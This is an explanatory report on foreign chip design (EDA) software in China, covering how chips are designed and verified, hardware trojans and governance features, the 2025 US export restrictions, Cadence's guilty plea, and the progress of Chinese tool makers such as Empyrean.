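# Foreign chip design software in China and the fear of hidden circuits on both sides

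## What is chip design software, and who supplies it to Chinese designers?

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design chips and check them before manufacture. An engineer writes code that describes what a chip should do, and EDA tools turn that code, through a long series of automatic steps, into the drawings a factory uses to make the chip. Three companies dominate the market: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, a branch of the German group Siemens that grew out of the American firm Mentor Graphics. Most Chinese chip designers use these companies' tools, including those who design processors for training and running AI models.

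The dependence worries people in both China and the United States. Each government suspects that the other's hardware may contain undeclared circuits. In 2025 the United States restricted sales of the tools to China for some weeks. Whether a foreign tool could add hidden circuits to a Chinese chip depends first on how much of the chip its designers can see, and they see less with each step of the design.

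### From specification to silicon

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to build an AI accelerator, a chip specialised for the multiplications and additions in a neural network. The company first specifies how fast the chip should be, how much power it may draw, how large it may be and what it may cost. Architects then decide how many multiplication units it needs, how much memory to put beside them and how wide to make the connections. They use software to simulate the options, but this stage produces documents and block diagrams that anyone on the team can read and debate.

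Engineers next write the register-transfer level code, or RTL, which describes what the chip does on each tick of its clock. They mostly use a language called SystemVerilog. An accelerator's core operation, multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, can be written in a single line that a competent engineer can easily understand. Every later description of the chip is harder to read, so engineers check those descriptions against the RTL.

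Much of the design comes from outside the company, though. Only about 20–30% of the RTL in most large chips is custom logic written in-house, according to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026). The rest consists of older designs and IP blocks, which are ready-made pieces of circuit that other firms license out, such as a processor core or a memory controller. IP blocks brought in 41% of the industry's $5.75 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, more than any class of design tool, according to the trade body ESD Alliance (2026). Some blocks arrive as RTL and others as finished layout. The industry's product categories, listed in SEMI's *2026 Reporting Criteria* (2026), also include software for producing encrypted blocks, which the customer's tools can process but its engineers cannot inspect.

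Engineers test the RTL before it goes any further, and this takes up to 70% of a project's effort. Simulators feed the design millions of random but legal inputs and compare the outputs with a reference model. Formal tools prove that a stated property holds for every possible input (for instance, that ordinary software can never write to a protected register), but they run out of capacity on large blocks. Both methods look for departures from specified behaviour, so they can miss an extra function that nobody specified and that stays inactive during the tests.

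The next step is synthesis, in which software automatically translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The tool takes in the RTL, a file of constraints on speed, area and power, and a library of small standard circuits that the foundry (the company that will manufacture the chip) can make. It first produces a generic network of gates, then maps that network onto the foundry's library, trying thousands of arrangements along the way. In doing so, it makes an enormous number of choices that no engineer reviews one by one. The line that multiplied two numbers becomes hundreds of gates, many with machine-generated names, and the tool merges them with neighbouring gates wherever this saves space. An engineer can trace a few wires in the netlist but cannot realistically read it from end to end like code.

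To catch errors at this step, designers use equivalence checking, a mathematical test of whether two descriptions of a circuit behave identically. They run it after synthesis and again after each later change to the netlist. The checker is also EDA software, and Synopsys and Cadence each sell one. The explainer *How a chip is designed* notes that design teams often run their post-synthesis checks with tools from a different supplier than the synthesis tool.

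Place and route turns the netlist into a layout, the geometric drawing of the chip. The tool places millions of cells, builds the network that distributes the clock signal, and runs wires through up to 19 layers of metal. It also adds circuitry that is not in the RTL: amplifiers for long wires, spare cells for late repairs, and chains of registers through which factory equipment will test the chip. These additions are legitimate and necessary, so an engineer who finds unfamiliar gates in a finished design has no particular reason for alarm. An engineer can zoom in on the layout with a viewer and recognise a single cell from its coloured shapes, but can tell little from them about what the cell is for.

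Sign-off is the last round of checks before manufacture. Software checks that every signal arrives on time, that the power supply is adequate across the chip, and that the drawing follows the foundry's geometric rules, of which there are more than 25,000 at the 3-nanometre generation. Another program extracts a netlist from the drawing and compares it with the netlist the layout tool started from. People read the reports and fix or waive the violations. Hardly anyone looks at the drawing itself except where a report shows a fault.

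The design company then sends the layout to the foundry, whose software alters the shapes again to compensate for optical distortion when they are printed on silicon. The chips come back some months later, and test equipment applies thousands of patterns to each one, which EDA software also computed.

The foundry is involved long before this handover, through a package of files called the process design kit. The kit specifies how fast each standard cell switches, how much power it uses, where its pins sit and which shapes the factory can print. Synthesis, layout and sign-off all depend on it. Foundries release the kits only under confidentiality agreements, and even their closest customers see how the transistors behave electrically but not the manufacturing recipe. So the Shanghai company trusts the foundry's files, other firms' IP blocks and the tools that combine them with its own code.

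### Why nobody can check the result by eye

AMD's MI455X accelerator, which Wong and colleagues use as their example of current complexity, has 320 billion transistors spread over 12 pieces of silicon. A person who looked at one transistor every second, without sleeping, would need about 10,000 years to see them all, and a thousand people would need about ten. They would still not know what the circuits do, because a circuit's function depends on how thousands of transistors connect.

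According to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026), designing chips by hand became impossible at the 65-nanometre generation, and manufacturers have since moved on to 3 and 2 nanometres. Engineers never inspect the whole design. They use software to compare one machine-made description of the chip with another, and look closely only where the two don't match. This works very well for catching honest mistakes, but its value against a deliberate addition depends on whether the comparison covers the altered part and whether the comparison software can be trusted.

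### Trojans, backdoors and governance features

A hardware trojan is a circuit that someone has deliberately added or altered, without the owner's knowledge, to do something the specification does not allow. A few gates that copy an encryption key to an outside pin would be one example. Gohil, Guo and colleagues explain in *ATTRITION* (2022) that someone could insert a trojan almost anywhere in the supply chain, from an IP supplier working on RTL to a foundry working on the layout.

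A Trojan has a trigger, which waits for a condition, and a payload, which then acts. In a simple case, the trigger watches the data for a particular 64-bit number, and the payload halts the chip when that number appears. Attackers usually build a trigger by combining wires whose values rarely change. If three independent wires each carry a 1 in only one clock cycle out of a million, all three will carry a 1 together about once in 32 years on a chip running at a billion cycles a second. Ordinary testing will not produce that combination, but an attacker who knows the right input can produce it at will.

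"Backdoor" is a wider term that covers any undeclared means of access or control, in hardware or software, whether planted or left by mistake. A debugging port that still accepts the factory's master password after the chip has gone on sale is a backdoor, even if an engineer just forgot to disable the password. Accusers in this field often move from alleging a backdoor to alleging a trojan, which requires much stronger evidence because they must also show intent.

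A governance feature is a function built into a chip so that an outside party can check or limit how the chip is used. For example, an accelerator might drop to a tenth of its speed unless it receives a new signed licence every month. Many such schemes would rely on attestation, a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it runs. The chip might use a secret key stored inside it to sign its serial number and a digital fingerprint of its firmware, and an inspector in another country could verify the signature without visiting the data centre.

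Suppose that someone adds the monthly licence check to a Chinese accelerator without telling its designers. The check is then a hardware trojan, because it is there on purpose, the owner does not know about it, and the specification does not allow it. The missing licence is the trigger and the slowdown is the payload. Gohil and colleagues count degraded performance among the harms that make a circuit malicious, so the check qualifies even if it serves arms control or safety, and the owner of the slowed chip would probably agree. The same gates would be a governance feature if the specification documented them and the buyer accepted them, so inspecting the circuit alone could not settle which of the two it was.

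### The three vendors and their place in China

Synopsys was founded in 1986 and a year later released Design Compiler, the first commercial synthesis tool. Cadence was formed by a merger in 1988 and became known for its layout tools. Mentor Graphics was founded in 1981. Siemens bought it for $4.5 billion in 2017 and renamed it Siemens EDA in 2021. Together the three companies took in around $16 billion in 2025 and hold over 85% of the world market, according to an estimate by Kundojjala and colleagues.

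Concentration is higher still at individual steps. The same paper gives Design Compiler 84–85% of synthesis, Synopsys's PrimeTime more than 90% of timing sign-off, and Siemens's Calibre more than 85% of the checks on the finished layout. Synopsys and Cadence also sell IP blocks, so one vendor can supply the synthesis tool, the tool that checks its output and some of the circuits passing through both. Switching is hard because a team that replaces its synthesis tool has to redo every later step, and large foundries such as TSMC and Samsung require a clean result from Calibre before they accept a design.

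The published market shares for China alone are often repeated but less reliable than that suggests. A summary labelled as AI-generated, attached to Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025), gives the three vendors 80–90% of a market worth about $3.75 billion in 2024, without a source or a definition of the market. Other published estimates are nearer 70%. Differing definitions alone could account for a gap of that size, since IP blocks make up two-fifths of the industry's worldwide revenue and an estimate may or may not include them.

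A rough check against the vendors' accounts casts doubt on the higher figure. Synopsys and Cadence together reported about $1.56 billion of sales in China for 2024, including IP blocks. For the three vendors to reach 80–90% of $3.75 billion, Siemens EDA would have had to sell $1.4 to $1.8 billion there, well over half of its worldwide revenue, which was estimated at $2.2 to $2.5 billion for 2025. Even a 70% share would require about $1.1 billion from Siemens EDA. Either the market total is too high or it counts sales that the vendors book elsewhere. There is little doubt that the three dominate in China, but the evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "most of the market".

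The sales figures themselves are more reliable. The Synopsys figures come from its annual accounts, as given in edgar.tools' *Segment Disclosure*, and from Zacks' *Synopsys Q2 Earnings Surpass Estimates Revenues Rise YY* (2026). The yearly Cadence figures are sums of the quarters listed in OpenCapital's *China — Revenue* (2026), and the 2026 percentage uses the company total that Cadence (2026) reported.

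| Sales in China | Synopsys (financial year to October) | Cadence (calendar year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $855 million (16% of company sales) | $680 million |
| 2024 | $990 million (16%) | $573 million |
| 2025 | $814 million (12%) | $680 million (13%) |
| One quarter of 2026 | $240 million (10%), February to April | $189 million (13%), January to March |

Siemens does not break out its design software, let alone the Chinese part of it.

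Synopsys's sales in China reached $851 million over the twelve months to January 2026, according to Stock Analysis' *Synopsys, Inc. (SNPS)* (2026). Part of the apparent recovery comes from Synopsys's purchase in July 2025 of Ansys, a maker of engineering simulation software, whose Chinese customers now count as its own. Without Ansys, Synopsys's sales in China fell by 22% in the 2025 financial year, according to Kundojjala and colleagues, who attribute the drop to tighter export controls and to Chinese tool makers winning customers that design for older manufacturing processes. Synopsys's management has acknowledged that the companies it is no longer allowed to sell to are looking for alternatives and typically find them in China.

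## What did the United States restrict in 2025, and what happened?

For about six weeks in mid-2025, the three main vendors needed a US government licence to sell design software to any company in China. Until then, the United States had restricted only particular customers, such as Huawei, and particular kinds of tool, so most of the trade was unrestricted. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, imposed the wider restriction in private letters and withdrew it the same way after a dispute over rare earths had eased.

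### Controls before 2025

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019. Exporters need a licence to sell American goods to organisations on the list, and BIS usually refuses it. HiSilicon, the Huawei subsidiary that designs its chips, could no longer buy American design tools or updates. Other Chinese designers still could, and Synopsys and Cadence each tripled their quarterly revenue in China between early 2017 and early 2022 (Kleinhans, 2022, *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma*).

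Two Republican members of Congress, Michael McCaul and Tom Cotton, thought controls on individual customers were not enough. Their letter to the Commerce Secretary appears in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Cotton Ask Administration to Restrict Sale of Chip-Making Software to China*. They cited Phytium, an ostensibly civilian Chinese firm that had used American tools to design processors for supercomputers at a military hypersonics laboratory. BIS listed Phytium only after the *Washington Post* reported this. McCaul and Cotton argued that Beijing could press any other Chinese designer into the same work, so every Chinese customer should need a licence.

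In August 2022, BIS imposed a narrower control on tools for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors, the gate, the electrode that switches the current on and off, surrounds the current's path on every side, which reduces leakage. Samsung uses them at its 3-nanometre generation and TSMC at 2 nanometres. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, had agreed on the measure in December 2021. Chinese foundries were far from making such transistors, so the control mainly affected Chinese firms that hoped to have future chips made abroad.

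Two more rules followed on 2 December 2024. According to Friedman and O'Casey (2024), in *Bureau of Industry and Security Final Rule Focuses on Advanced-Node Integrated Circuit*, one added 140 organisations to the Entity List. Empyrean, the largest Chinese maker of design tools, was among them. The listing restricts what Empyrean can buy from American suppliers but not what it can sell to Chinese designers. The other rule created a control on software for designing advanced packages, which join several pieces of silicon into one product and are now used in most large AI accelerators. Exporting that software to China requires a licence, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. The same rule also changed the legal status of licence keys, and this change mattered more to ordinary customers.

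None of these rules covered the everyday tools for synthesis, layout and checking. Most of those tools fall under export control number 3D991, which exists for anti-terrorism reasons and does not by itself require a licence for China. A Chinese company that was not on a US restricted list and had no military ties could buy them much as a German company could.

### From 23 May to 2 July 2025

On 23 May 2025, BIS told Cadence by letter that the company needed a licence to supply design software under 3D991, or the related technology under 3E991, if any party to the deal was in China or was a Chinese military user anywhere in the world. Export Compliance Daily's *Multiple Companies Disclose Receiving BIS Orders to Halt China Exports* (2025) reports these details from Cadence's stock-exchange filing. In a separate case against Cadence, which ended two months later, BIS classed IP blocks, which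 are ready-made circuit designs, under 3E991, so the licence requirement covered them as well as the design tools.

Siemens said that the government informed the industry on the same day. Synopsys said it received its letter on 29 May, one day after giving investors a forecast for the year, and it suspended that forecast. Cadence did not change its forecast, according to Schnitger Corporation's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025).

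A source at a Chinese design company told Caixin that by 29 May engineers in China could no longer download Cadence's software or Siemens's Calibre, although Synopsys's downloads still worked. On 30 May Reuters reported that Synopsys had stopped taking new orders in China.

Lawyers call this kind of instruction an "is informed" letter. Export rules normally change through a published regulation that binds everyone, but BIS may also inform a single company that a particular export needs a licence, and that requirement binds the company as a regulation would. BIS had traditionally used these letters to restrict specific products going to specific customers or destinations. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* describes the May letters as a new use of the tool, because they treated all of China as an unacceptable risk. The letters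 bound only the companies that received them, so a small vendor without one could legally keep selling.

The official reason was the risk that the software would be put to military use, but that was probably not the only reason. China had been slow to approve exports of rare earths, a group of metals needed for strong magnets in motors and weapons, and Washington thought the delay violated the spirit of a trade truce the two governments had reached in Geneva earlier in May. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes the ban as a response to that delay, and as closer to a negotiating tactic than a lasting policy. BIS had also sent a similar letter to Enterprise Products Partners, an unrelated company that runs oil and gas pipelines. It lifted the restrictions on that company and the software vendors together, which also suggests that the ban was a negotiating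 tactic.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping spoke by telephone on 5 June, and their negotiators met in London a few days later. On 27 June China's commerce ministry announced a framework under which China would review applications to export controlled goods and the United States would cancel some of its restrictions, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China* (2025). BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July, forty days after issuing the first. By the next day Siemens had restored full access and resumed sales and support, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025). The Entity List and the controls of 2022 and 2024 stayed in force.

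### How a tool licence works

Chinese designers kept working through those forty days because of how vendors license their tools. A customer downloads the program and separately receives a key file. The file specifies which tools the customer may run, how many copies may run at once, on which server and until what date. It also contains a code that reveals any tampering. When an engineer starts a tool, it requests a licence from a server inside the company. The server checks the key file and, if a licence is free, reserves it until the engineer closes the program.

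The vendor typically plays no part in that exchange, so it cannot suddenly disable a tool unless it has built in another way to do so. The law did not require the vendor to disable tools. Kirkland & Ellis explain that it did not affect software already installed on computers in China, but it prohibited updates, patches and other services.

Chip design software does not run without a key. Between 2016 and 2021, gaps in Cadence's systems allowed Huawei, the Chinese foundry SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron to keep downloading software after BIS had listed them. They never received keys for most of it, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, but BIS still treated the downloads as illegal exports.

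Since December 2024, US law has treated each software key a vendor supplies as a new export of the software it unlocks, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions on Semiconductors and Advanced Computing* (2024). A company that bought a tool in 2023, when it needed no export licence, may therefore be unable to renew the key after a new control takes effect.

License keys commonly last about three years. If renewals are spread evenly over time, fewer than 4% of three-year keys would have expired during the forty-day ban. Had the ban continued, a third would have expired after a year and all of them after three. A design team might lose its most important tool in the first month of a three-year ban or in the last, depending on when it signed.

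Other losses would have come sooner. Foundries keep revising the process design kits that describe their manufacturing, and the vendors build those revisions into new versions of their tools. A team with last year's software can usually finish a chip on a process it already knows, but it may be unable to start one on a newer process. It also loses bug fixes and the help of the vendor's engineers when a tool crashes or produces a strange result. Deliveries of new IP blocks would have stopped as well, and a missing memory controller can delay an accelerator just as a missing layout tool can.

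Licensing also produces information about the customer, because the licence server logs who used which tool and for how long. The customer holds this log, but contracts often let the vendor audit it. Some programs can also report suspected unlicensed copies over the internet, though many design companies keep their engineering computers offline, which blocks such reports. The log does not contain the design, but it might show that a company has two hundred people working on layout, and therefore that a large chip is near completion. Support requests can reveal more, because a customer who wants a fault fixed often sends the vendor the piece of circuit that caused it.

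Hosted software is a partial exception. For years, BIS held that a foreigner who logs in to software on an American server does not receive an export if they cannot download the software and are given no key, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese design company could in principle work this way during an export ban, but it would have to keep its whole design on a computer in the United States. A company worried about foreign interference would be unlikely to accept that.

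Some Chinese start-ups use localised versions of hacked American software, according to Kharon (2025), a firm that researches sanctions risks. These copies bypass the key, but their users are not entitled to updates or support.

### What the restriction cost

There is little evidence of damage, and most of it concerns the vendors. Shares in Synopsys and Cadence fell sharply in May and rose again when the restriction ended. GigaDevice, a large Chinese designer of memory chips and microcontrollers, warned investors in June that reduced access to key software could harm its design work, but the warning doesn't show that any chip was late.

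Cadence sold 19% more in China in 2025 than in 2024, although it was the first to receive a letter. Synopsys sold less there, but its decline had begun earlier. On an earnings call in late May, its chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, said the slowdown in China would continue and attributed part of it to the cumulative effect of export restrictions. In September 2025 Synopsys reported a weak quarter for IP blocks, and its shares lost more than a third of their value in a day. Management said the new restrictions had disrupted the start of chip projects in China, but it also blamed trouble at a large foundry customer and some of its own product decisions. Synopsys probably lost some business because of the six weeks of restrictions, but they can't account for most of its decline in China, since its closest competitor grew there in the same year.

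### Cadence's guilty plea

On 28 July 2025, less than four weeks after BIS withdrew the letters, Cadence pleaded guilty to conspiring to break export controls. The case concerned sales between 2015 and 2020, not the May restriction. The customer was the National University of Defense Technology, which answers to China's Central Military Commission. BIS had listed the university in February 2015 because it used American components in supercomputers that the US government believed supported nuclear weapons work.

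Cadence's Chinese subsidiary sold to the university under the customer name Central South CAD Center. Cadence's customer database listed this customer at 54 Beiya Road in Changsha. No such address exists, but 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus. Cadence staff installed equipment on the campus, and university personnel downloaded software from Cadence's website, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc*. Some employees hid the customer's identity from the company's compliance staff. In May 2015 one of them emailed colleagues telling them to be careful about which name they used.

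The prosecutors counted 56 illegal exports worth $45.3 million. Hardware sales made up $22 million of this, IP blocks $10.8 million, loans (mostly of hardware) $9.9 million and software $2.6 million. Hardware in this business is mainly emulators, large machines that imitate a chip before it is manufactured. Cadence's lawyers in the United States discovered the connection in September 2020 and stopped the sales. The company then let the customer transfer its contracts to Phytium, the firm in McCaul and Cotton's letter, and transferred software and IP blocks to Phytium before cutting it off too in March 2021.

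BIS imposed a $95 million penalty, and the criminal and civil payments totaled about $140 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *US Software and Semiconductor Company Resolves Criminal and Civil Export Control Enforcement*.

The case shows that a listed organisation can keep buying through an alias for years. It is weaker evidence for requiring a licence for every Chinese customer, as McCaul and Cotton wanted. The false address was in Cadence's own records, and some of its salespeople knew who the customer was, so better internal checks would have caught this without affecting the thousands of engineers at other firms. Still, an agency that relies on vendors to know their customers has good reason to worry when a vendor's head office takes five years to find out who one of them is.

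### The October threat and the position in December 2026

On 9 October 2025 China announced much wider controls on rare earths. The next day Trump said that on 1 November he would impose an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on "any and all critical software". He did not define the phrase, but design software was an obvious candidate because his administration had restricted it five months earlier in the same trade dispute. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and China agreed to suspend its new controls for a year. No software controls took effect on 1 November.

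As of December 2026, the controls on chip design software are essentially the same as in December 2024. Listed companies such as Huawei cannot buy design software without a licence. Nobody in China can freely buy tools for gate-all-around chips or the controlled packaging software. Other Chinese designers can buy the rest, and both American vendors reported substantial sales in China in early 2026.

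BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, deals mostly with Chinese companies that rent AI computing power abroad. It also amends a January 2025 rule, which makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign foundries.

Under that earlier rule, a foundry outside China that makes a logic chip at the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer must presume that the chip is an advanced AI processor for data centres, which needs an export licence. The foundry could overcome the presumption in three ways:

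- The designer had "approved" or "authorised" status under the US rules.
- The foundry itself verified that the chip fell below the limits.
- A packaging company on a US-approved list verified that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, the basic limit.

Smaller designers without official status relied on the second and third. Both are now closed to any designer that is located in China or has its ultimate parent there, according to 이 (2026) in the South Korean *Electronic Times* report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. They are also closed to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. 이 writes that the closures are meant to stop Chinese owners from setting up front companies in South-East Asia and splitting an AI processor into parts that each stay under the transistor limit.

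A Shanghai company might design a 7-nanometre driver-assistance chip with 12 billion transistors and have it made by a foundry in Taiwan. Until November 2026, the chips could be shipped to China once an approved packager had counted the transistors. Now the foundry has to treat them as AI processors unless the designer has official status or the US government grants a licence. A committee reviews applications to BIS and decides whether to approve them, and BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) sets the deadline for applying at 31 December 2026. A Chinese company has little reason to expect approval. The largest Chinese AI chips were already above the limits, so the change most affects firms that make smaller, more ordinary products.

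Under the rule, these firms can still buy American design tools, but they have fewer foundries to send their designs to. Some will probably move to foundries in China. Kleinhans expected Chinese foundries to be more willing than foreign ones to work with Chinese tool makers, so the manufacturing rule may also move some customers away from American software.

### Is design software a good chokepoint?

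In export policy, a chokepoint is a product that an industry cannot do without and that very few companies can supply. During the May restriction, Trey Campbell, the head of investor relations at Synopsys, said the chip supply chain had two chokepoints, design software and manufacturing equipment. Stewart Randall, a consultant in Shanghai who sells design tools, told the *Washington Post* in 2021 that every Chinese chip company he had met in ten years used Synopsys, Cadence or both.

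Kleinhans gives the fullest argument that the position will last. A modern design passes through more than forty steps, and only the three main vendors cover all of them for every type of chip. They spend over 35% of their revenue on research, which a small competitor cannot match. Foundries also have a reason to use few suppliers, because they must work closely with each one to model a new manufacturing process accurately in its software. Chinese tool makers have needed help from TSMC or Samsung to support processes finer than 14 nanometres, and Washington could cut off that help too. In 2022 he thought a complete Chinese alternative for the most advanced chips was highly unlikely before 2030.

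He also thought a ban on everything went further than necessary if the aim was to hold back China's most advanced designers, because the control on gate-all-around tools would most likely be enough. Wider restrictions give Chinese companies a reason to pay for local tools they would otherwise reject as inferior. Many Chinese tool start-ups date from after 2018, when the technology dispute intensified, and three Chinese tool makers listed their shares between December 2021 and August 2022. At the time, China provided around 16% of Synopsys's and Cadence's revenue, and some of that money funded the research that kept them ahead.

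The timing of a ban's effects strengthens the substitution argument. A ban does little harm in its first weeks because installed tools still run, and the harm grows as license keys expire and new manufacturing processes arrive. But the incentive to find a replacement begins immediately, and even the threat of a ban creates it. A six-week ban is therefore close to the worst way to slow Chinese chip design, because it stops hardly any chips and gives every Chinese design manager a reason to test a second supplier.

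The restriction may have worked better as a bargaining counter. China agreed to review rare-earth exports, and the United States gave up a restriction that it seems never to have meant to keep. But the deal covered other goods too, so nobody outside the talks can say how much the software restriction contributed. The tactic also gets weaker with use, since customers who have been through one cut-off and the threat of another will prepare for a third. A ban lasting several years would do serious damage if the license keys ran out before Chinese tools could replace the American ones, but much less if the replacements came first.

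## How far have China's own design tools come?

Chinese companies now sell software for almost every step of chip design. Designers of analogue circuits or display panels can do the whole job with it. For large digital chips, including AI accelerators, Chinese tools cover most of the steps, but the ones that turn a netlist into a layout are weaker than their American equivalents, and their makers have only recently got them to work together.

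Two analysts at the broker China Galaxy Securities, 吴 and 胡 (2025), give the broadest estimate in *国产 EDA 并购潮涌，AI+先进制程驱动“芯片之母”崛起*. They put the coverage of mature Chinese products at 100% for analogue, memory, radio and display circuits, mostly for the 14-nanometre generation, with some tools reaching 7 or 5 nanometres. For digital chips they estimate 80%, also mostly at 14 nanometres, with some tools at 7. They estimate 70% for software used in manufacturing and 60% for packaging.

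They took these figures from a paper by Liu Weiping and colleagues. Liu appears to be the chairman of Empyrean, the largest Chinese vendor. Coverage also measures only whether a mature Chinese product exists, and customers free to choose might still prefer the American one.

### Analogue circuits and displays

An analogue circuit, such as a voltage regulator or a radio receiver, may have only a few thousand transistors, and an engineer chooses the size and position of each one more or less by hand. The software therefore has much less to automate than in a digital design. It provides a drawing editor, a simulator that calculates voltages and currents, and programs that check the finished layout.

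Empyrean, founded in Beijing in 2009, sells a complete set of tools for this work, and similar sets for memory, radio and display circuits. It is strongest in displays. A display panel is a very large circuit on glass that repeats nearly the same pixel millions of times, and the three main vendors never paid this market much attention. Empyrean's customers include BOE and TCL CSOT, two of the world's largest panel makers. Wu and Hu describe Empyrean as the only company in the world with a complete tool set for panels.

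Two other listed companies work closer to the foundries. Primarius makes software for measuring transistors and turning the measurements into the equations that circuit simulators use. Its customers include TSMC and Samsung, which is rare for a Chinese vendor. Semitronix designs test structures and measuring equipment that help foundries find out why some chips are defective.

### Empyrean's accounts and market share

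Empyrean's revenue rose 8.4% to 1.32 billion yuan in 2025, or about $185 million, according to Quartr's *Empyrean Technology (301269) H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Its net profit fell 44% to 61 million yuan, mainly because it spent more on research and staff. It spent 859 million yuan, or 65% of revenue, on research. Synopsys spends about 35% of its revenue on research, but its research budget is still about twenty times as large.

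Empyrean's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 rose 19% to 960 million yuan and its net profit reached 27 million, according to 张 (2026) in *重磅收购！芯片EDA龙头华大九天，拟出资不超2.2亿元控股“专精特新中小企业”奇捷科技*. But the company received 53 million yuan in government subsidies, and excluding one-off items it lost 31 million. It was profitable in the third quarter without those items. Research still took 66% of revenue over the nine months, according to 中财网's *华大九天Q3盈利暴增11倍 数字EDA全流程拐点将至* (2026). Empyrean said that technical services produced most of the growth in the first half, so its software sales probably grew more slowly than total revenue.

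The state-owned China Electronics Corporation has controlled Empyrean since 2024. Empyrean's market value at the end of October 2026 was 47 billion yuan, about 36 times its 2025 revenue. At that price, investors must expect it to take over a good part of the foreign vendors' business in China.

Empyrean has taken very little of the Chinese market so far. Its share was 5.9% in 2024, according to the figures 吴 and 胡 use. Li Panpan, writing for the trade publication JW Insights, put it at 6% for 2020, and another estimate for that year is about 5%. The company grew a lot between those years, but so did the market.

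Estimates of the combined share of all Chinese vendors vary more. Investment analysts often put it at about 20%, while the trade site 集微网 put it below 15% in March 2025. The lower figure fits the 2024 data better. That year the three main vendors had 77.7%, Ansys and the American firm Keysight had another 8.1%, and China's Empyrean had 5.9%. That leaves 8.3% for everyone else, so Chinese vendors together had at most about 14%.

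In *国产 EDA 龙头的“势”与“术”*, the brokers 田 and 邱 (2022) forecast that Chinese vendors would sell 4.07 billion yuan of tools in 2025, or 22% of an 18.5 billion yuan market. Their growth rate implies a share of about 12% in 2020, so the share seems to have risen by a couple of percentage points in four years, compared with the ten they expected in five.

Chinese toolmakers' share of the home market is probably still rising. Synopsys and Cadence together sold about 4% less in China in 2025 than in 2024, even though Synopsys gained Ansys's customers, while Empyrean's total sales grew by 8%. Reinsch and Junusova, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, also see a slow decline in the American share of chip design and design tools.

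### The digital flow, step by step

In digital design, a better tool gets a faster or smaller chip out of the same RTL. The table lists the main Chinese tools for each step. Vendors seldom say which customers used which tool on which chip, so the last column has gaps.

| Step | Chinese tools | Process generation and known users |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating and checking the RTL | UniVista, X-Epic | Works for any process |
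| Synthesis | Giga Design Automation | Mostly 14 nm, like Chinese digital tools in general |
| Adding test circuitry | UniVista; Yiruixin, part-owned by Semitronix | No generation or users announced |
| Place and route | AmazeSys from Xinxingji; Yifang Lianchuang; Giga | "Well-known" Chinese design companies, unnamed |
| Late repairs to the netlist | Easylogic ECO | Down to 5 nm; nearly 100 design companies, unnamed |
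| Wire and power analysis | Phlexing's GloryEX and GloryBolt | Huawei; generation undisclosed |
| Timing and layout checks | Empyrean's XTime and Argus | Empyrean has over 700 customers for all its products |
| Packaging | Xpeedic, Empyrean | Lowest coverage, about 60% |

The early steps are the easiest for a newcomer. A simulator reads RTL, which engineers write in a publicly standardised language, and needs no confidential foundry data. A cautious customer can run UniVista's simulator alongside an American one for a few months and compare the results. 吴 and 胡 think some Chinese vendors can already compete with foreign ones in synthesis, formal verification and layout checks, though they cite no head-to-head tests.

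Place and route is much harder because every decision affects the others. If the tool moves a cell to make room, its wires get longer and its signals arrive later. The tool may then add an amplifier to speed up the signal, but that needs room too, so other cells have to move. A good tool reaches a layout that meets all its targets. A weaker one may leave thousands of violations for engineers to fix by hand, and at 7 nanometres there can be too many to fix before the deadline.

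In October 2026, Empyrean announced that it would pay about 149 million yuan for 6.9% of Xinxingji (芯行纪), which makes the place-and-route tool AmazeSys. In its filing, Empyrean acknowledged that Chinese place-and-route tools now exist but still fall short of the international level, according to 陈 (2026) in *瞄准布局布线环节 国产EDA龙头华大九天1.49亿元参股芯行纪*. Empyrean already owned 7.1% of Yifang Lianchuang, another maker of such tools, and expects the two investments to complement each other.

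Its next purchase is Easy-Logic (奇捷科技), a Shenzhen company that specialises in late design repairs. Suppose an engineer finds a fault in the RTL two weeks before the design is due at the foundry. Running synthesis again could change millions of gates and ruin a finished layout. A repair tool instead compares the old netlist with the corrected RTL and searches for the smallest patch that makes them match. The patch might be forty gates, which the layout tool can fit into the spare cells. Easy-Logic's tool works on processes as fine as 5 nanometres, according to 财经网's *301269，宣布重要收购！* (2026).

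Empyrean (华大九天) plans to pay 219 million yuan for just over half of Easy-Logic, which would raise its holding to 74%, according to its notice *关于对外投资暨收购奇捷科技（深圳）有限公司控制权的公告* (2026). The parties had not yet signed the contract when Empyrean published the notice. Easy-Logic lost 19 million yuan in 2025 on revenue of 32 million. Empyrean wants Easy-Logic's developers, who have won international competitions in design algorithms, and its technology for logic optimisation, which Empyrean lists as one of its own weaknesses.

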